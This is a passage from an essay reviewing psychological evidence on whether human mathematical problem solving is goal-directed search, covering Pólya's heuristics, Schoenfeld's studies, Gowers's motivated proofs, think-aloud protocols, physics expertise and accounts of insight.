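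These programs had goals in the sense Yudkowsky's remark about subtheorems requires, because they set subgoals, pursued them and dropped the ones that did not help. Their goals did not extend beyond the problem. GPS stopped when it had matched the two expressions, and nothing in its problem space represented the people who ran it or the computer it ran on. Like a chess program, they searched without broad agency. This may be only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because his claim concerns strong problem solving, and the Logic Theorist failed on 14 elementary theorems while GPS worked on puzzles and exercises.

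Newell and his colleagues made a narrow claim about how their programs describe people. They held that a program describes "one organism in a particular class of situations", and that a theorist has to modify it when the organism or the situation changes. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, went further and wrote that one can view means–ends problem solving as a general characterization of the structure of human cognition.

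The choice of subjects limits what the logic studies can show. According to Alan Schoenfeld's *Learning to think mathematically* (1992), Newell and Simon excluded anyone who knew what the symbols meant, because they wanted to find productive ways of manipulating symbols without understanding them, as their programs would have to. People who don't know that a symbol stands for "if … then" can do little except compare shapes and apply rules. A mathematician who knows what a statement means can also see that it is false, or that it resembles something she has proved before. The studies are therefore good evidence that people search when they lack understanding, but weaker evidence about how they work when they have it. Excluding meaning also makes it impossible to see people reuse what they know about tools or other people, which Yudkowsky thinks is how humans do mathematics.

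### Teaching the heuristics

Pólya meant his heuristics to be useful to learners, so we can ask whether teaching them makes people better at solving problems. Schoenfeld recounts in a 2024 chapter that Pólya's ideas about problem solving drew him from mathematics into education research. He has also recalled that his main intuition at the time was that students could learn to use these strategies with the right kind of help. Earlier attempts to teach them had been discouraging, because students who learned general advice mostly failed to apply it to unfamiliar material.

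Schoenfeld's explanation was that each of Pólya's heuristics is a label for a family of narrower strategies. Someone who already knows the strategies can recognize them under the label, but a beginner can't work out the strategies from the label. One of his examples is the advice to examine special cases. To find a formula for 1/2! + 2/3! + … + n/(n+1)! (where 3! means 3 × 2 × 1), the useful special cases are n = 1, 2 and 3. The sums are 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24, which suggests the formula 1 − 1/(n+1)!.

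Now suppose the problem is to find how reversing the order of a polynomial's coefficients changes its roots. Working through polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 3 in turn leads to unwieldy formulas, so it is much better to choose polynomials that factorize easily. The roots of x² − 5x + 6 are 2 and 3, and the roots of 6x² − 5x + 1 are 1/2 and 1/3, so reversing the coefficients seems to turn each root into its reciprocal. The solver examines special cases in both problems, but knowing how to choose them for the sum is little help with the polynomials.

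In *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance* (1979), Schoenfeld tested whether more explicit teaching would work. Seven upper-year college students practised on the same problems, but only some were told by name which strategies the solutions used. The strategies were few and fairly specific, such as looking for an argument by induction if the problem contained a whole-number parameter, or trying a similar problem with fewer variables. The students who received this training improved more than the others, but the sample was very small, and Schoenfeld had picked problems that at least one of the strategies would solve. The result suggests that people can learn narrower strategies when someone spells them out, but it provides little evidence about whether they can tell when a strategy will help.

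The narrower strategies look less like search than Pólya's general advice does. "If there is a whole-number parameter, try 1, 2 and 3" ties a feature of the problem to an action, and an experienced solver may apply it without considering where it will lead. Rules of this kind are central to Anderson's theory. He argued that Newell and Simon's framework could not by itself explain why people vary or how they improve with practice, so he added production rules, which pair a condition with an action and grow stronger with use. He compared their role to that of stimulus-response links in older theories of learning. The condition can include the goal, so a solver who follows such rules may still respond to the goal. But with enough practice the rules may become habits, like the drilled student's factorizing.

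### Gowers on motivated proofs

Pólya's heuristics describe how to look for a proof, but published proofs rarely show how anyone found them. In *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project* (2022), Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist, noted that no algorithm can tell, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Yet people regularly find long proofs, seemingly with remarkably little backtracking. Gowers wanted to know what makes it possible for people to find these proofs, and to write programs that would find them in the same way.

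Gowers's central idea is the motivated proof, which *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) credits to Pólya, who introduced it in 1949. On the project's website, Gowers defines a fully motivated proof as one whose steps are correct and also "explainable as the result of a natural search process". He wants to exclude "rabbits out of hats", steps that appear without explanation and turn out to do exactly what the proof needs.

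He illustrates the difference with the equation x² − 46x + 525 = 0. Announcing that 21 and 25 satisfy it is correct but unmotivated. Announcing that the left side equals (x − 23)² − 4 is also unmotivated, though less so. In the motivated version, the solver starts from a kind of equation she already knows how to solve, (x + a)² = b, and tries to put the given equation into that form. Expanding gives x² + 2ax + a² − b = 0. For this to match, 2a must be −46, so a = −23, and a² − b must be 525, so b = 529 − 525 = 4. The equation is therefore (x − 23)² = 4, and x is 23 plus or minus 2. She finds a and b by comparing the equation she has with the form she wants, which is means–ends analysis.

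Gowers describes a similar technique for harder problems in *Creating a database of motivated proofs* (2025). Suppose a mathematician has to show that an object with a certain property exists. She could guess an object and check it. Or she could leave the object unspecified, start proving that it has the property, and write down whatever she needs to assume about it. If all goes well, she learns from these assumptions what to look for. She is then using the goal to produce options as well as to choose between them.

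Other moves that Gowers allows depend only partly on the goal. In one of his examples, the task is to show that a certain function takes the value 1 somewhere. A mathematician will think of the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous function that takes two values also takes every value in between. The theorem comes to mind partly because of the form of the goal and partly because the function is continuous, which she notices "without really thinking about it". This is the kind of pattern recognition that Ngo had in mind, although here the mathematician uses it in a search.

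Motivated proofs, whose steps make sense in light of what the prover was trying to do, support the claim that human mathematics is goal-directed search less than they seem to. Gowers explained in the abstract of a March 2026 talk that a motivated proof is a presentation that makes clear where the ideas come from, and need not be the history of how anyone found the proof. He decided against simply collecting mathematicians' recollections, partly because it can be hard to remember where an idea came from even seconds after having it, and partly because he was more interested in the mathematical reasons than in the person. A motivated proof therefore shows that a goal-directed solver could have found the result, though the person who did find it may have done so another way.

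Gowers's method also filters out the cases that would count against the claim. His project is designing its rules to exclude steps that seem to come from nowhere, so a large collection of motivated proofs can't show that mathematicians never come up with such steps. A better test is whether someone can find a motivated version of a proof that seems to depend on a magical idea. Gowers says he has occasionally taken such proofs and, after thinking very hard, found a plausible account of how somebody might have had the idea. But he already knew the idea, which made the task much easier than the original discovery.

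Gowers also names a proof that looks hard to motivate. In 2016 Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt solved the cap-set problem, which concerns how many points one can choose in a certain finite space with no three on a line. Their solution used polynomials in a way that Gowers calls "magic-seeming". They took the idea from an earlier paper by Croot, Lev and Pach, which introduced it in its first lemma with almost no explanation. If anyone can derive that lemma from standard moves, it will be good evidence that goal-directed search can reach even very surprising ideas.

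Gowers reports that mathematicians examine why each guess failed and modify it until something works, rather than guessing until they get lucky, and that they then leave the failures out of the published paper. This is testimony from one very good mathematician, so it needs checking against records made while people are solving problems. But it describes goal-directed search more directly than any finished proof could, because a guess only fails in relation to something the guesser was trying to achieve.

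### What the heuristics leave out

Many of Pólya's heuristics are moves directed by the goal, but the heuristics don't include a rule for choosing the next move. A solver facing a hard problem could work backwards, draw a figure, generalize or look for an auxiliary problem, and most of these attempts will lead nowhere. Gowers thinks that good mathematicians have a "nose" for when they are making progress, which lets them abandon most of the possibilities early. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), he called this ability to prune the search mysterious and suggested that people acquire much of their research skill by doing research. This sense of progress could be the planning of thoughts that Taylor expects in strong provers or only a trained ranking of possible moves, and Pólya's heuristics are compatible with both.

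The heuristics also leave out what the solver knows. Schoenfeld's five categories for analysing mathematical thinking are the knowledge base, problem-solving strategies, monitoring and control, beliefs and affects, and practices. Pólya's advice mostly concerns the strategies. A solver who looks at the unknown in the box problem still needs to know Pythagoras' theorem, and one who has met the problem before may remember the answer. We therefore need empirical evidence, not just a list of heuristics, to determine how much of a strong mathematician's work is search and how much is memory.

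Finally, the heuristics apply once someone has taken up a problem and wants to solve it. In an entry on determination and hope, Pólya warned against treating problem solving as a purely intellectual affair, because will and emotion play an important part in it. He thought that students need to want the solution, and that teachers should set problems interesting enough to create that desire. GPS needed no such desire. It applied its procedure until it succeeded or ran out of things to try. The desire Pólya described is only to solve one problem, and a student can have it without any larger ambition. Even so, Pólya, who did more than any other writer to describe mathematical reasoning as a series of steps, gave a role to the emotions that Ngo thought were separable from reasoning.

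## Search and control in think-aloud studies

Psychologists can check recollections like Gowers's by recording what people say while they solve a problem. These think-aloud protocols are the most direct evidence we have on whether human mathematics is goal-directed search.

### Collecting and coding a protocol

The participant usually practises talking aloud on an easy task. The researcher then gives them the real problem, asks them to say everything that comes to mind, and records the session. If the participant goes quiet, the researcher reminds them to keep talking but doesn't ask why they did something, because answering would take new thinking. Afterwards the researchers transcribe the recording, split the transcript into short segments and assign each segment to a category. A second person codes some of the same transcripts to check whether the two coders agree.

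If someone working on Pólya's water problem says that pouring off four leaves five, that five is no good, and that it would work if the small vessel already had one in it, a coder would record a state (5 quarts in the large vessel), a judgment that this state doesn't meet the goal, and a subgoal (1 quart in the small vessel). From enough segments like these, a researcher can map the part of the problem space the solver explored and the path they took through it.

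Many psychologists distrusted think-aloud records because behaviourists had discredited introspection as a method. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, pointed out that this was inconsistent, since experimenters counted a participant's final "yes" or "no" as hard data but dismissed what the same person said while reaching that answer. Ericsson and Simon proposed treating spoken thoughts as behaviour that a theory has to explain, like reaction times or eye movements, without assuming that people describe their own minds accurately.

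In one of their examples, an experimenter asks people whether they used subgoals. A yes is weak evidence, because someone could say yes without remembering anything about the solution. If a person instead names a particular subgoal that is relevant to the problem and fits the other evidence of how they solved it, it is hard to see where it came from unless they had it in mind.

Ericsson and Simon also distinguished reports by how much extra work the speaker has to do. At Level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words. At Level 2, they put into words something they held in another form, such as an image. At Level 3, the instructions require more, such as reporting only certain thoughts or giving reasons. They predicted that speaking would change people's thinking only if they had to report something they would not otherwise have attended to, as they usually do at Level 3. They were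 also wary of asking people afterwards how they had done a whole series of tasks, since people may piece together a plausible general account from a few memories.

According to the same theory, people can report only what they attend to, and with practice they stop attending to the intermediate steps of a task. An expert's protocol may therefore contain much less of the reasoning than a beginner's, even if the expert once worked through the same steps.

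### Whether speaking changes the thinking

Fox, Ericsson and Best tested whether thinking aloud changes performance in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who did the same task in silence. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts, however, improved performance. Every kind of reporting tended to make people slower.

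These results fit the theory well, but Ericsson was testing his own theory, and an average over 94 studies could hide tasks in which talking hurts performance. Some researchers have reported that talking hinders people recognizing faces or working on puzzles that depend on a sudden idea. People may have little to put into words in either kind of task.

Even when talking has no effect on performance, a protocol may omit thoughts or include ones that never occurred. Invented thoughts are usually the more serious error, because a researcher will analyse them as if they were real. But omissions are at least as serious when the question is how much people search, because an unmentioned search looks the same in a transcript as no search.

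### Subgoals in the Game of 24

Coding protocols takes so long that many of the classic studies had only one or a few participants. Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated the coding and ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. Participants played the Game of 24, in which the player combines four whole numbers between 1 and 13 to make 24, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

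With 2, 5, 8 and 11, for example, a player might notice that 8 + 11 + 5 is 24, but that leaves the 2 unused. Another player might start from the target. Since 24 is 8 × 3, the player needs to make 3 from 2, 5 and 11, and (11 − 5) ÷ 2 does it.

The researchers recruited 700 people in the United States through an online platform and assigned 640 of them to think aloud and 60 to work without being asked to speak. Each person tried ten problems, with three minutes for each. Software monitored the audio and prompted people to say more if they had been too quiet over the previous 20 seconds. After removing trials for reasons such as corrupted audio or recordings with nothing relevant on them, the researchers had 4,947 trials from 541 people.

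A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a search graph. Each point in the graph is a set of numbers still available, and each link is an operation the person considered. A subgoal is a link running backwards from 24 to the state the person was trying to reach. Two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand, which took each of them more than eight hours on average. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coded everything in under two hours. It agreed with the human coders less closely than they agreed with each other, but the researchers judged its graphs good enough to analyse in bulk.

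People thinking aloud solved 49% of the problems and the silent group solved 53% of the same ones, a nearly statistically significant difference. Thinking aloud also took about seven seconds longer per problem. But the same problems were hard for both groups, so there was no sign that talking had changed how people reasoned, which agrees with the meta-analysis.

Subgoals were rare, appearing in 445 trials (9.0%), and 58% of participants never set one. They were usually a pair of factors of 24 or a single number, as in "Can I make 12?" Participants succeeded in 65% of trials with exactly one subgoal, compared with 53% of trials with none. They succeeded in 47% of trials with more than one subgoal, which was not reliably different from the rate with none. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that working backwards can help, and that people who set several subgoals may have been struggling after failing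 to reach the first.

The link between subgoals and success was weaker or not statistically significant in the graphs from two other language models, which made many more coding errors. Even with the best model's graphs, the comparison doesn't show that setting a subgoal caused the success, because a hand that contains an 8 and a 3 makes the factors of 24 easy to see and may also be easier to solve.

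The 9.0% figure covers only subgoals, which in this study are steps back from 24 that the person said aloud and the model recognized, so it may miss trials in which people were thinking about the goal. For example, a player might add 8 and 11, see that 5 more would make 24, and then drop the idea because the 2 is left over. That player has been comparing the results with the goal, but the graph may show only forward steps. The researchers mention that a remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here" doesn't fit any of their categories, though it plainly comes from thinking about the target. So people rarely worked backwards in this game, but they could have been searching toward the goal in every trial.

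The study also could not have found that people weren't searching, because the researchers assumed search in order to draw the graphs. They compared the human graphs with those of a program that chose legal operations at random. Different people tended to try the same sequences of two or three operations, far more than the program did. This shows that they shared strategies, though a common habit of preferring easy sums could also produce the pattern. Giving people the same four numbers with a different target, such as 30, would be more informative. If their first operations changed, the target was guiding them from the start.

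The failures show that a search can go wrong before any comparison with the goal takes place, because people may never consider the step they need. Twenty-nine of the problems could not be solved without division, and people solved only 20% of these, compared with 59% of the others. Of the participants who got them wrong, 47% never tried to divide.

All of this is weak evidence about strong mathematical problem solving. The participants were adults with at least a secondary education who earned 10 cents for each solution, and few people have probably spent years practicing the Game of 24.

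### Working backward and forward in physics

In the late 1970s, psychologists compared beginners with experts on textbook physics problems, which are mathematical enough to be relevant here, to find out what skill changes. Larkin, McDermott and colleagues (1980), in *Expert and Novice Performance in Solving Physics Problems*, reported that novices work back from the unknown to the givens, while experts work forward from the givens to the unknown. Hambrick (1998), in a summary of the article, gives the example of a block sliding down a slope. The solver knows the length of the slope l, its angle to the horizontal x and the coefficient of friction y, and must find the block's speed v at the bottom. If the block starts from rest, the two methods proceed as follows.

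| Step | Novice, from the unknown | Expert, from the givens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v² = 2al contains v, but the acceleration a is missing | Gravity along the slope is mg sin x, and friction is y·mg cos x |
| 2 | a = F/m contains a, but the net force F is missing | The difference, divided by m, gives a = g(sin x − y cos x) |
| 3 | F = mg sin x − y·mg cos x needs nothing further | v² = 2al gives v |
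| 4 | Substitute back to get a, and then v | |

The novice uses means–ends analysis. Each missing quantity becomes a subgoal, and the novice has to remember a chain of subgoals before calculating anything, whereas the expert never mentions any.

This evidence comes from very few people. The comparison that made the contrast prominent, reviewed in *Expertise in Problem Solving* (Chi, Glaser and Rees, 1981), was Simon and Simon's study of one expert and one novice. Both worked on problems about motion in a straight line, and the expert was about four times as fast. Simon and Simon wrote a small program to imitate each person. The two programs contained essentially the same equations but had different rules for choosing the next one, and that difference was enough to reproduce the order in which each person used them. In *Models of Competence in Solving Physics Problems* (1980), Larkin, McDermott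 and colleagues built fuller programs that also handled forces. The weaker and stronger versions differed in their strategy for choosing principles and in how automatically they applied each one.

The pattern doesn't hold in every subject. Trafton and Reiser found that novices learning the programming language LISP tended to reason forward, from the input data toward the goal. Those made to work backward had more difficulty than those who worked forward or chose freely. In mathematics, Clayton Lewis compared professional mathematicians with students on tricky school equations such as x + 2(x + 2(x + 2)) = x + 2. The mathematicians almost never saw the answer in one step, and Lewis found that their performance didn't differ sharply from the students', except that they made fewer mistakes.

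### Whether forward work is stored search

The physics experts showed fewer goals than the beginners, which Ngo could take as support for the view that strong problem solving is mostly pattern recognition. Chi and colleagues remarked that the novice's strategy "appears to be more goal oriented and sophisticated" than the expert's. They suggested that the expert may know in advance that direct calculation will reach the answer, and so not need to plan, or may have ready-made routines for simple problems. They also noted Larkin's finding that experts return to elaborate means–ends analysis and planning when problems become harder.

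Larkin went on to model how a beginner might become an expert, in a program that Chi and colleagues describe. The program, which she at first called Barely Able, works backward like the novices. Whenever it uses an equation to find a quantity, it adds a new rule to its memory. For example, if it has found acceleration from the starting speed, the final speed and the time, the new rule is that whenever those three are known, acceleration is known too. After enough problems, the rules apply as soon as their conditions hold, and the program, now called More Able, works forward. Chi and colleagues consider it unrealistic that the model learns every rule from a single success, but it shows that the same goals can produce both backward and forward work.

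This is close to Yudkowsky's account of trained intuition and of the cat's pounces. On this view, an expert's recognition comes from a consequentialist process, though the expert doesn't compare outcomes when using it.

Chi and colleagues report Adriaan de Groot's finding that chess masters considered no more moves than novices and looked no further ahead. The masters seemed to choose a good move without any search, and then searched a little to test it. They could also reconstruct a real position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds, but lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. They had accumulated a large store of familiar patterns, each linked to moves worth considering. Their brief search is still goal-directed, and it is presumably how they find out when a familiar pattern is misleading.

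However, people can also apply stored solutions without being guided by the goal. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments with water-jar problems much like Pólya's. Participants solved a series of problems with one formula, such as getting 100 units with jars holding 21, 127 and 3 by computing 127 − 21 − 3 − 3. Later they had to get 20 units with jars holding 23, 49 and 3. The old formula still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 is 20, but so does 23 − 3. Many people used the longer method. They reached the goal, but as with the drilled student's factorizing, the goal wasn't what led them to that method.

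The protocol doesn't show whether a physicist's forward work is goal-directed. The outcome test described earlier would help. Suppose the experimenter keeps the sliding block and asks only how hard it presses on the slope. The answer is mg cos x, and the acceleration is irrelevant. A physicist who still begins by computing the acceleration is following a habit, while one who goes straight to the force has taken the question into account, even if neither mentions this while thinking aloud. The results of Larkin and colleagues don't settle which is typical, because the problem required the quantities their experts computed.

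### Learning better without a specific goal

John Sweller, an educational psychologist, found evidence that complicates Larkin's picture of how expertise develops. In *Development of Expertise in Mathematical Problem Solving* (1983), Sweller, Mawer and Ward gave novices motion problems that asked either for one particular quantity, as usual, or for as many quantities as they could calculate. They also studied geometry problems. People who practised without a specific goal began working forward, as experts do, sooner. Other researchers have called this the goal-free effect.

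Students told to find every angle they can are unable to work backward from a goal, so they look at what the known angles give. Someone who must find one particular angle looks for a theorem containing it, finds that the theorem needs another angle, and then has to look for that one. Sweller argues that this second method, means–ends analysis, leaves little attention for noticing which moves go with which situations, because the solver has to keep in mind the present state, the goal, the difference between them and any unfinished subgoals. *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) supports this with a computer model, in which means–ends analysis needed more working memory, and an experiment with trigonometry problems, in which students given a conventional goal made more errors on a simultaneous memory task.

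Sweller had already found something similar with mazes. People who knew the exit's location were worse at learning the simple pattern of moves that led there. They kept choosing moves that brought them closer to the exit, so they paid little attention to the order of the moves that worked.

If this is right, learners can acquire the rules that experts apply on sight by exploring with a much vaguer aim, perhaps more easily than through backward search. Skill at reaching a goal is then partly separate from the process of acquiring that skill. Larkin's program, which learns only from quantities it sought in order to find an answer, models one route to expertise among others.

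People in the goal-free condition still had a goal, which was to find as many values as possible, and the experimenters measured their learning by whether they could later solve ordinary problems with goals. The results therefore don't show that goals are unnecessary. The method also depends on there being few things to calculate. An exercise on motion may have five quantities, but a mathematician who tried to deduce everything she could from the definition of a prime number would never finish. The larger the problem space, the more a solver needs some sense of which consequences are worth deriving. Even a number theorist who explores without a particular theorem in mind pursues what looks interesting.

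### Schoenfeld's timelines

Textbook exercises hide the decisions that matter most in research, because the chapter they appear in usually tells the student which method to use. Schoenfeld therefore recorded students and mathematicians working on unfamiliar problems without that help. He studied how they managed their time and knowledge, which is what "control" means here.

Schoenfeld divided each recording into episodes, stretches in which the solver is doing one kind of thing. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which applies the scheme to text written by AI models, lists the original six types as reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. Schoenfeld plotted the episodes against time and marked where the solver commented on how the work was going.

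The timeline Schoenfeld presented as typical of students shows two people who read the problem, quickly chose an approach and kept at it for the full twenty minutes, despite clear signs that they were getting nowhere. When he asked how the approach would have helped, they couldn't say. One problem that produced this behaviour was to find the largest triangle that fits in a circle. Students guessed correctly that it is equilateral and began calculating its area, which doesn't show that no other triangle is larger. A short argument shows that the largest triangle must be equilateral. If two sides of a triangle in the circle are unequal, moving the corner between them along the arc until they are equal makes the triangle taller on the same base, and therefore larger.

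Schoenfeld reported in *Learning to think mathematically* on more than a hundred videotapes of college and high school students working on math problems. In roughly 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly picked a direction and never reconsidered it. If that direction was wrong, the attempt was bound to fail, whatever else they knew.

These students wrote each line of algebra to find the area, but they had stopped asking whether the area would help solve the original problem. They therefore never dropped a subgoal that wasn't helping. Although their work was goal-directed from line to line, it was hardly so over the twenty minutes as a whole.

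Schoenfeld contrasted students with a mathematician working on a difficult two-part problem. The mathematician spent more than half of his time trying to understand the problem, and didn't start detailed calculations until he was confident that he had the right approach. He often commented on his progress, saying for example that he wasn't sure where to start, or that he needed only one more technique to get the answer. He had fewer of the relevant facts at hand than most of the students who tried the same problem, and many of his ideas led nowhere. He solved it because he abandoned those ideas in time, whereas most of the students failed.

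One of the problems Schoenfeld used shows how analysing what a goal requires can lead to a solution. The solver has to draw, with ruler and compass, a line parallel to the base of a triangle that divides it into two parts of equal area, and then say whether the same can be done for five parts. A solver who asks what the line must be like before drawing it will see that it cuts off a smaller triangle of the same shape, and that areas of similar triangles vary as the square of their heights. The small triangle must therefore have 1/√2 of the original height, a length that ruler and compass can produce. Five equal parts need heights of √(1/5), √(2/5) and so on times the original, which are no harder to construct.

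In an earlier analysis from 1981, Schoenfeld found that experts working on unusual problems made an evaluative remark about once a minute. They asked themselves whether this was what they wanted, judged a method too powerful to be the right one, or predicted that a subproblem would be difficult before attempting it. Novices chose an approach with little thought about whether it would work and followed it for ten or twenty minutes.

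A single mathematician working on one problem could be exceptional, and he differed from the students in many ways besides control. Schoenfeld's teaching gives better evidence that control itself matters. In his problem-solving course, he walked around while students worked in groups and asked them what exactly they were doing, why they were doing it and how it would help them. Students found the questions hard to answer at first, but later began asking them of themselves. In fewer than 20% of the attempts recorded after the course, students chose an approach quickly and never reconsidered it, and they succeeded more often. The course also taught heuristics and gave students a lot of practice, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the questions.

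Schoenfeld's questions required students to name an action, predict its result and say how the result would be useful. This is nearly a definition of consequentialist cognition applied to one's own thinking. Even able students, some of whom had done well in college mathematics, had to learn to do it.

### Twelve mathematicians at work

In *The Cyclic Nature of Problem Solving* (2005), Carlson and Bloom recorded 12 mathematicians thinking aloud as they worked on four problems. Most were established researchers and the rest were doctoral students. The problems needed little advanced knowledge but were not routine even for this group.

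Carlson and Bloom divide problem solving into four phases similar to Pólya's: orienting, planning, executing and checking. After orienting themselves, the mathematicians cycled through planning, executing and checking, often several times in one problem. If the check failed, they went back to planning with what they had learned. By comparison, Schoenfeld's 60% of student attempts amount to one short plan followed by one long execution.

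Within the planning phase, Carlson and Bloom found a smaller cycle in which the mathematician conjectures that an approach might work, imagines how it would go and evaluates the result before writing anything down. One of their problems can illustrate this cycle. A square sheet of paper, white on one side and black on the other, has an area of 3 square inches. Someone folds one corner over onto the diagonal so that the visible surface is half black and half white, and the solver must find how far the corner now lies from the fold.

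A solver might consider using the distance itself as the unknown, imagine the area formulas, and wonder whether something simpler is available. She might then consider the leg length s of the folded triangle. The black area would be s²/2 and the fold would remove or cover s² of the white, giving one equation in one unknown, which is good enough to try. The equation s²/2 = 3 − s² gives s² = 2, so the distance from the corner to the fold is s/√2, or 1 inch. This checks, because the black area is 1 and the white area is 3 − 2 = 1.

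Choosing s over the distance in this way is control with an explicit prediction, because the solver imagines where each approach leads before she commits to one. Taylor argued that a prover of hard theorems would come to plan its thoughts like this, and Carlson and Bloom observed people doing it. Their evidence is limited because people don't voice every plan they reject, and an observer has to infer some of the cycle from brief remarks and pauses. Carlson and Bloom also attribute the mathematicians' good decisions to a large, well-connected store of knowledge and to their ability to manage frustration. A mathematician can imagine where an approach will lead partly because she has followed similar ones before.

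### What expertise changes

Results differ on how much experts think about their own progress. Simon and Simon's expert, a physicist, made about one comment per problem on the process of solving it, while their novice made about five. Schoenfeld's experts commented constantly, and his novices hardly at all. The difference is probably due to how hard the problems were for the solvers. The physicist was doing exercises that were routine for him, so he had nothing to decide. The mathematicians in Schoenfeld's and Carlson and Bloom's studies didn't know how to solve their problems, so they had to make choices.

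People therefore seem to stop searching explicitly on problems they have learned to recognize. On problems at the edge of their ability, experts search more deliberately than students do, mainly by predicting which approaches are worth the time and giving up the bad ones. Strong problem solving means solving problems without a ready method, so the evidence on unfamiliar problems should count for more. That evidence supports Yudkowsky's view that human mathematics is very much about goals, and it fits his remark that people depart less from the consequentialist ideal as they become more able.

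The claim that human mathematics is goal-directed search therefore needs some qualification. It poorly describes how experts do routine calculations, which may rely on the stored results of earlier search or exploration, or on habit. It only partly describes weaker solvers, who search from one line to the next but often lose track of why. It describes mathematicians working on hard problems well, but the evidence for this comes from perhaps a few dozen people, most of whom worked for under an hour on a problem someone else had chosen.

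The protocols provide almost no evidence about broad agency, because the experimenter chose the problem. Every goal that a coder can identify in them, from making 3 out of 2, 5 and 11 to halving a triangle, belongs to the problem, and participants took part for a fee, for a course or as a favour to a colleague. Protocols also record only what solvers can put into words, so if the decisive idea comes after a long silence, the transcript doesn't show how the solver reached it.

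## Insight, impasse and unconscious work

Many mathematicians say that their best ideas came suddenly, without any reasoning they could put into words. Psychologists call a solution or key idea that arrives like this an insight. Insights often follow an impasse, when the solver has no promising move left. If the decisive ideas in mathematics come this way, deliberate search may contribute only the preparation and checking. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about where such ideas come from, but neither cited any evidence.

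### Poincaré's account

The best-known report of mathematical insight comes from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, and the Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Henri Poincaré* reproduces it at length. For fifteen days Poincaré tried to prove that functions of a certain kind, which he later called Fuchsian, could not exist. He sat at his table for an hour or two each day and tried a great many combinations without success. One evening he drank black coffee and couldn't sleep. Ideas collided in his mind "until pairs interlocked", and by morning he had shown that a class of these functions did exist.

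He next wanted to write the functions as the quotient of two series. He worked out what properties the series would need if they existed, then built series that had them. Gowers describes this technique of leaving an object unspecified until one knows what properties it needs. Then he left Caen, where he lived, on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus, it occurred to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry, in which Euclid's rule about parallel lines fails. He felt certain, went on with a conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

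A similar idea came to Poincaré on a clifftop walk, after he had given up in disgust on some questions in arithmetic that seemed to have nothing to do with his earlier work. Back in Caen, he attacked the remaining difficulties systematically and overcame all but one. The solution to the last one came to him in the street during his military service.

Poincaré inferred that his mind had been working unconsciously. He thought such work is fruitful only after days of deliberate effort that seem to have failed. He also thought more conscious work must follow, because the feeling of certainty that comes with an insight is sometimes wrong. In his experience, unconscious work never produced a finished calculation, only a starting point for one. He suggested that the unconscious mind combines ideas blindly and that only combinations appealing to a mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness.

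Poincaré had to explain how unconscious work finds good combinations of ideas, since there are far too many possible combinations for a blind process to hit on them. He compared ideas to atoms hooked to a wall. Conscious work unhooks some of them, and they keep moving and colliding while the mathematician rests. The will did not pick these atoms at random, because "it pursued a perfectly determined aim". So even on Poincaré's account the goal guides which ideas are combined, although a feeling for beauty, rather than a comparison with the goal, selects the result.

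### What recollection can show

Jacques Hadamard, another French mathematician, took Poincaré's lecture as the starting point for *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). He reports that a noise once woke him abruptly and the solution to a problem he had long worked on appeared at once, in a quite different direction from his earlier attempts. He also quotes Carl Friedrich Gauss, who had failed for years to prove a theorem in arithmetic and then succeeded as if by a flash of lightning, but could not say how the solution connected to what he already knew. Liljedahl, a mathematics education researcher, describes how Hadamard turned Poincaré's ideas into a theory with four stages: initiation, incubation (a period away from the problem), illumination and verification.

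Hadamard argued that pure chance could not explain such discoveries. If it could, he wrote, the cause of typhus could just as easily have occurred to one of Charles Nicolle's nurses as to Nicolle, who had thought about such matters for years. This is a good argument that preparation matters, but it doesn't explain what happens in the mind between the preparation and the insight.

Recollections are weak evidence on that question. Poincaré published his account in 1908, more than 25 years after the events. People remember an idea that struck them on an omnibus better than one that came at a desk, and better than the many omnibus rides when no idea came. Without knowing how often ideas come in each setting, we can't tell whether time away from the problem helps. Poincaré said that most mathematicians in one survey agreed with him, but Hadamard complained that such surveys asked only about successes,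 when the reasons for failure were at least as important, and that most of the replies came from people whose names were no longer known.

Poincaré could not observe unconscious work. He inferred it from having no memory of conscious work, and he may have forgotten a few minutes of thought on the journey. He considered the possibility that rest had only refreshed his mind and judged it less probable, but his memories fit both explanations. He also described watching his own unconscious ideas collide on a sleepless night, a sensation Hadamard had never had.

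### Feelings of warmth

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by asking people how close they feel to the answer before they know it. If people solve problems by means–ends analysis, they should have some idea. In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) asked people to rate how "warm" they were, in the sense of the children's game, while they worked. Every 15 seconds, at the sound of a click, they marked a 3-centimetre line running from cold to hot.

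The insight problems were short puzzles. In one, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days, and the solver must say when they covered half of it (day 59). In Metcalfe and Wiebe's first experiment, 19 people gave usable warmth ratings on five such puzzles and five problems that researchers had modelled as step-by-step search, including a water-jar problem. Warmth rose slightly more gradually on the search problems. The rank correlation between problem type and how steeply warmth rose was 0.26 on one measure and 0.23 on another.

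A second experiment compared insight puzzles with school algebra and found a somewhat larger difference, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.32 among 39 students. In the last minute before a correct answer, warmth ratings rose on the algebra problems and hardly changed on the puzzles. Before starting, students could partly predict which algebra problems they would solve, but their predictions about the puzzles were no better than chance. On average they expected to solve 59% of the puzzles but solved 34%.

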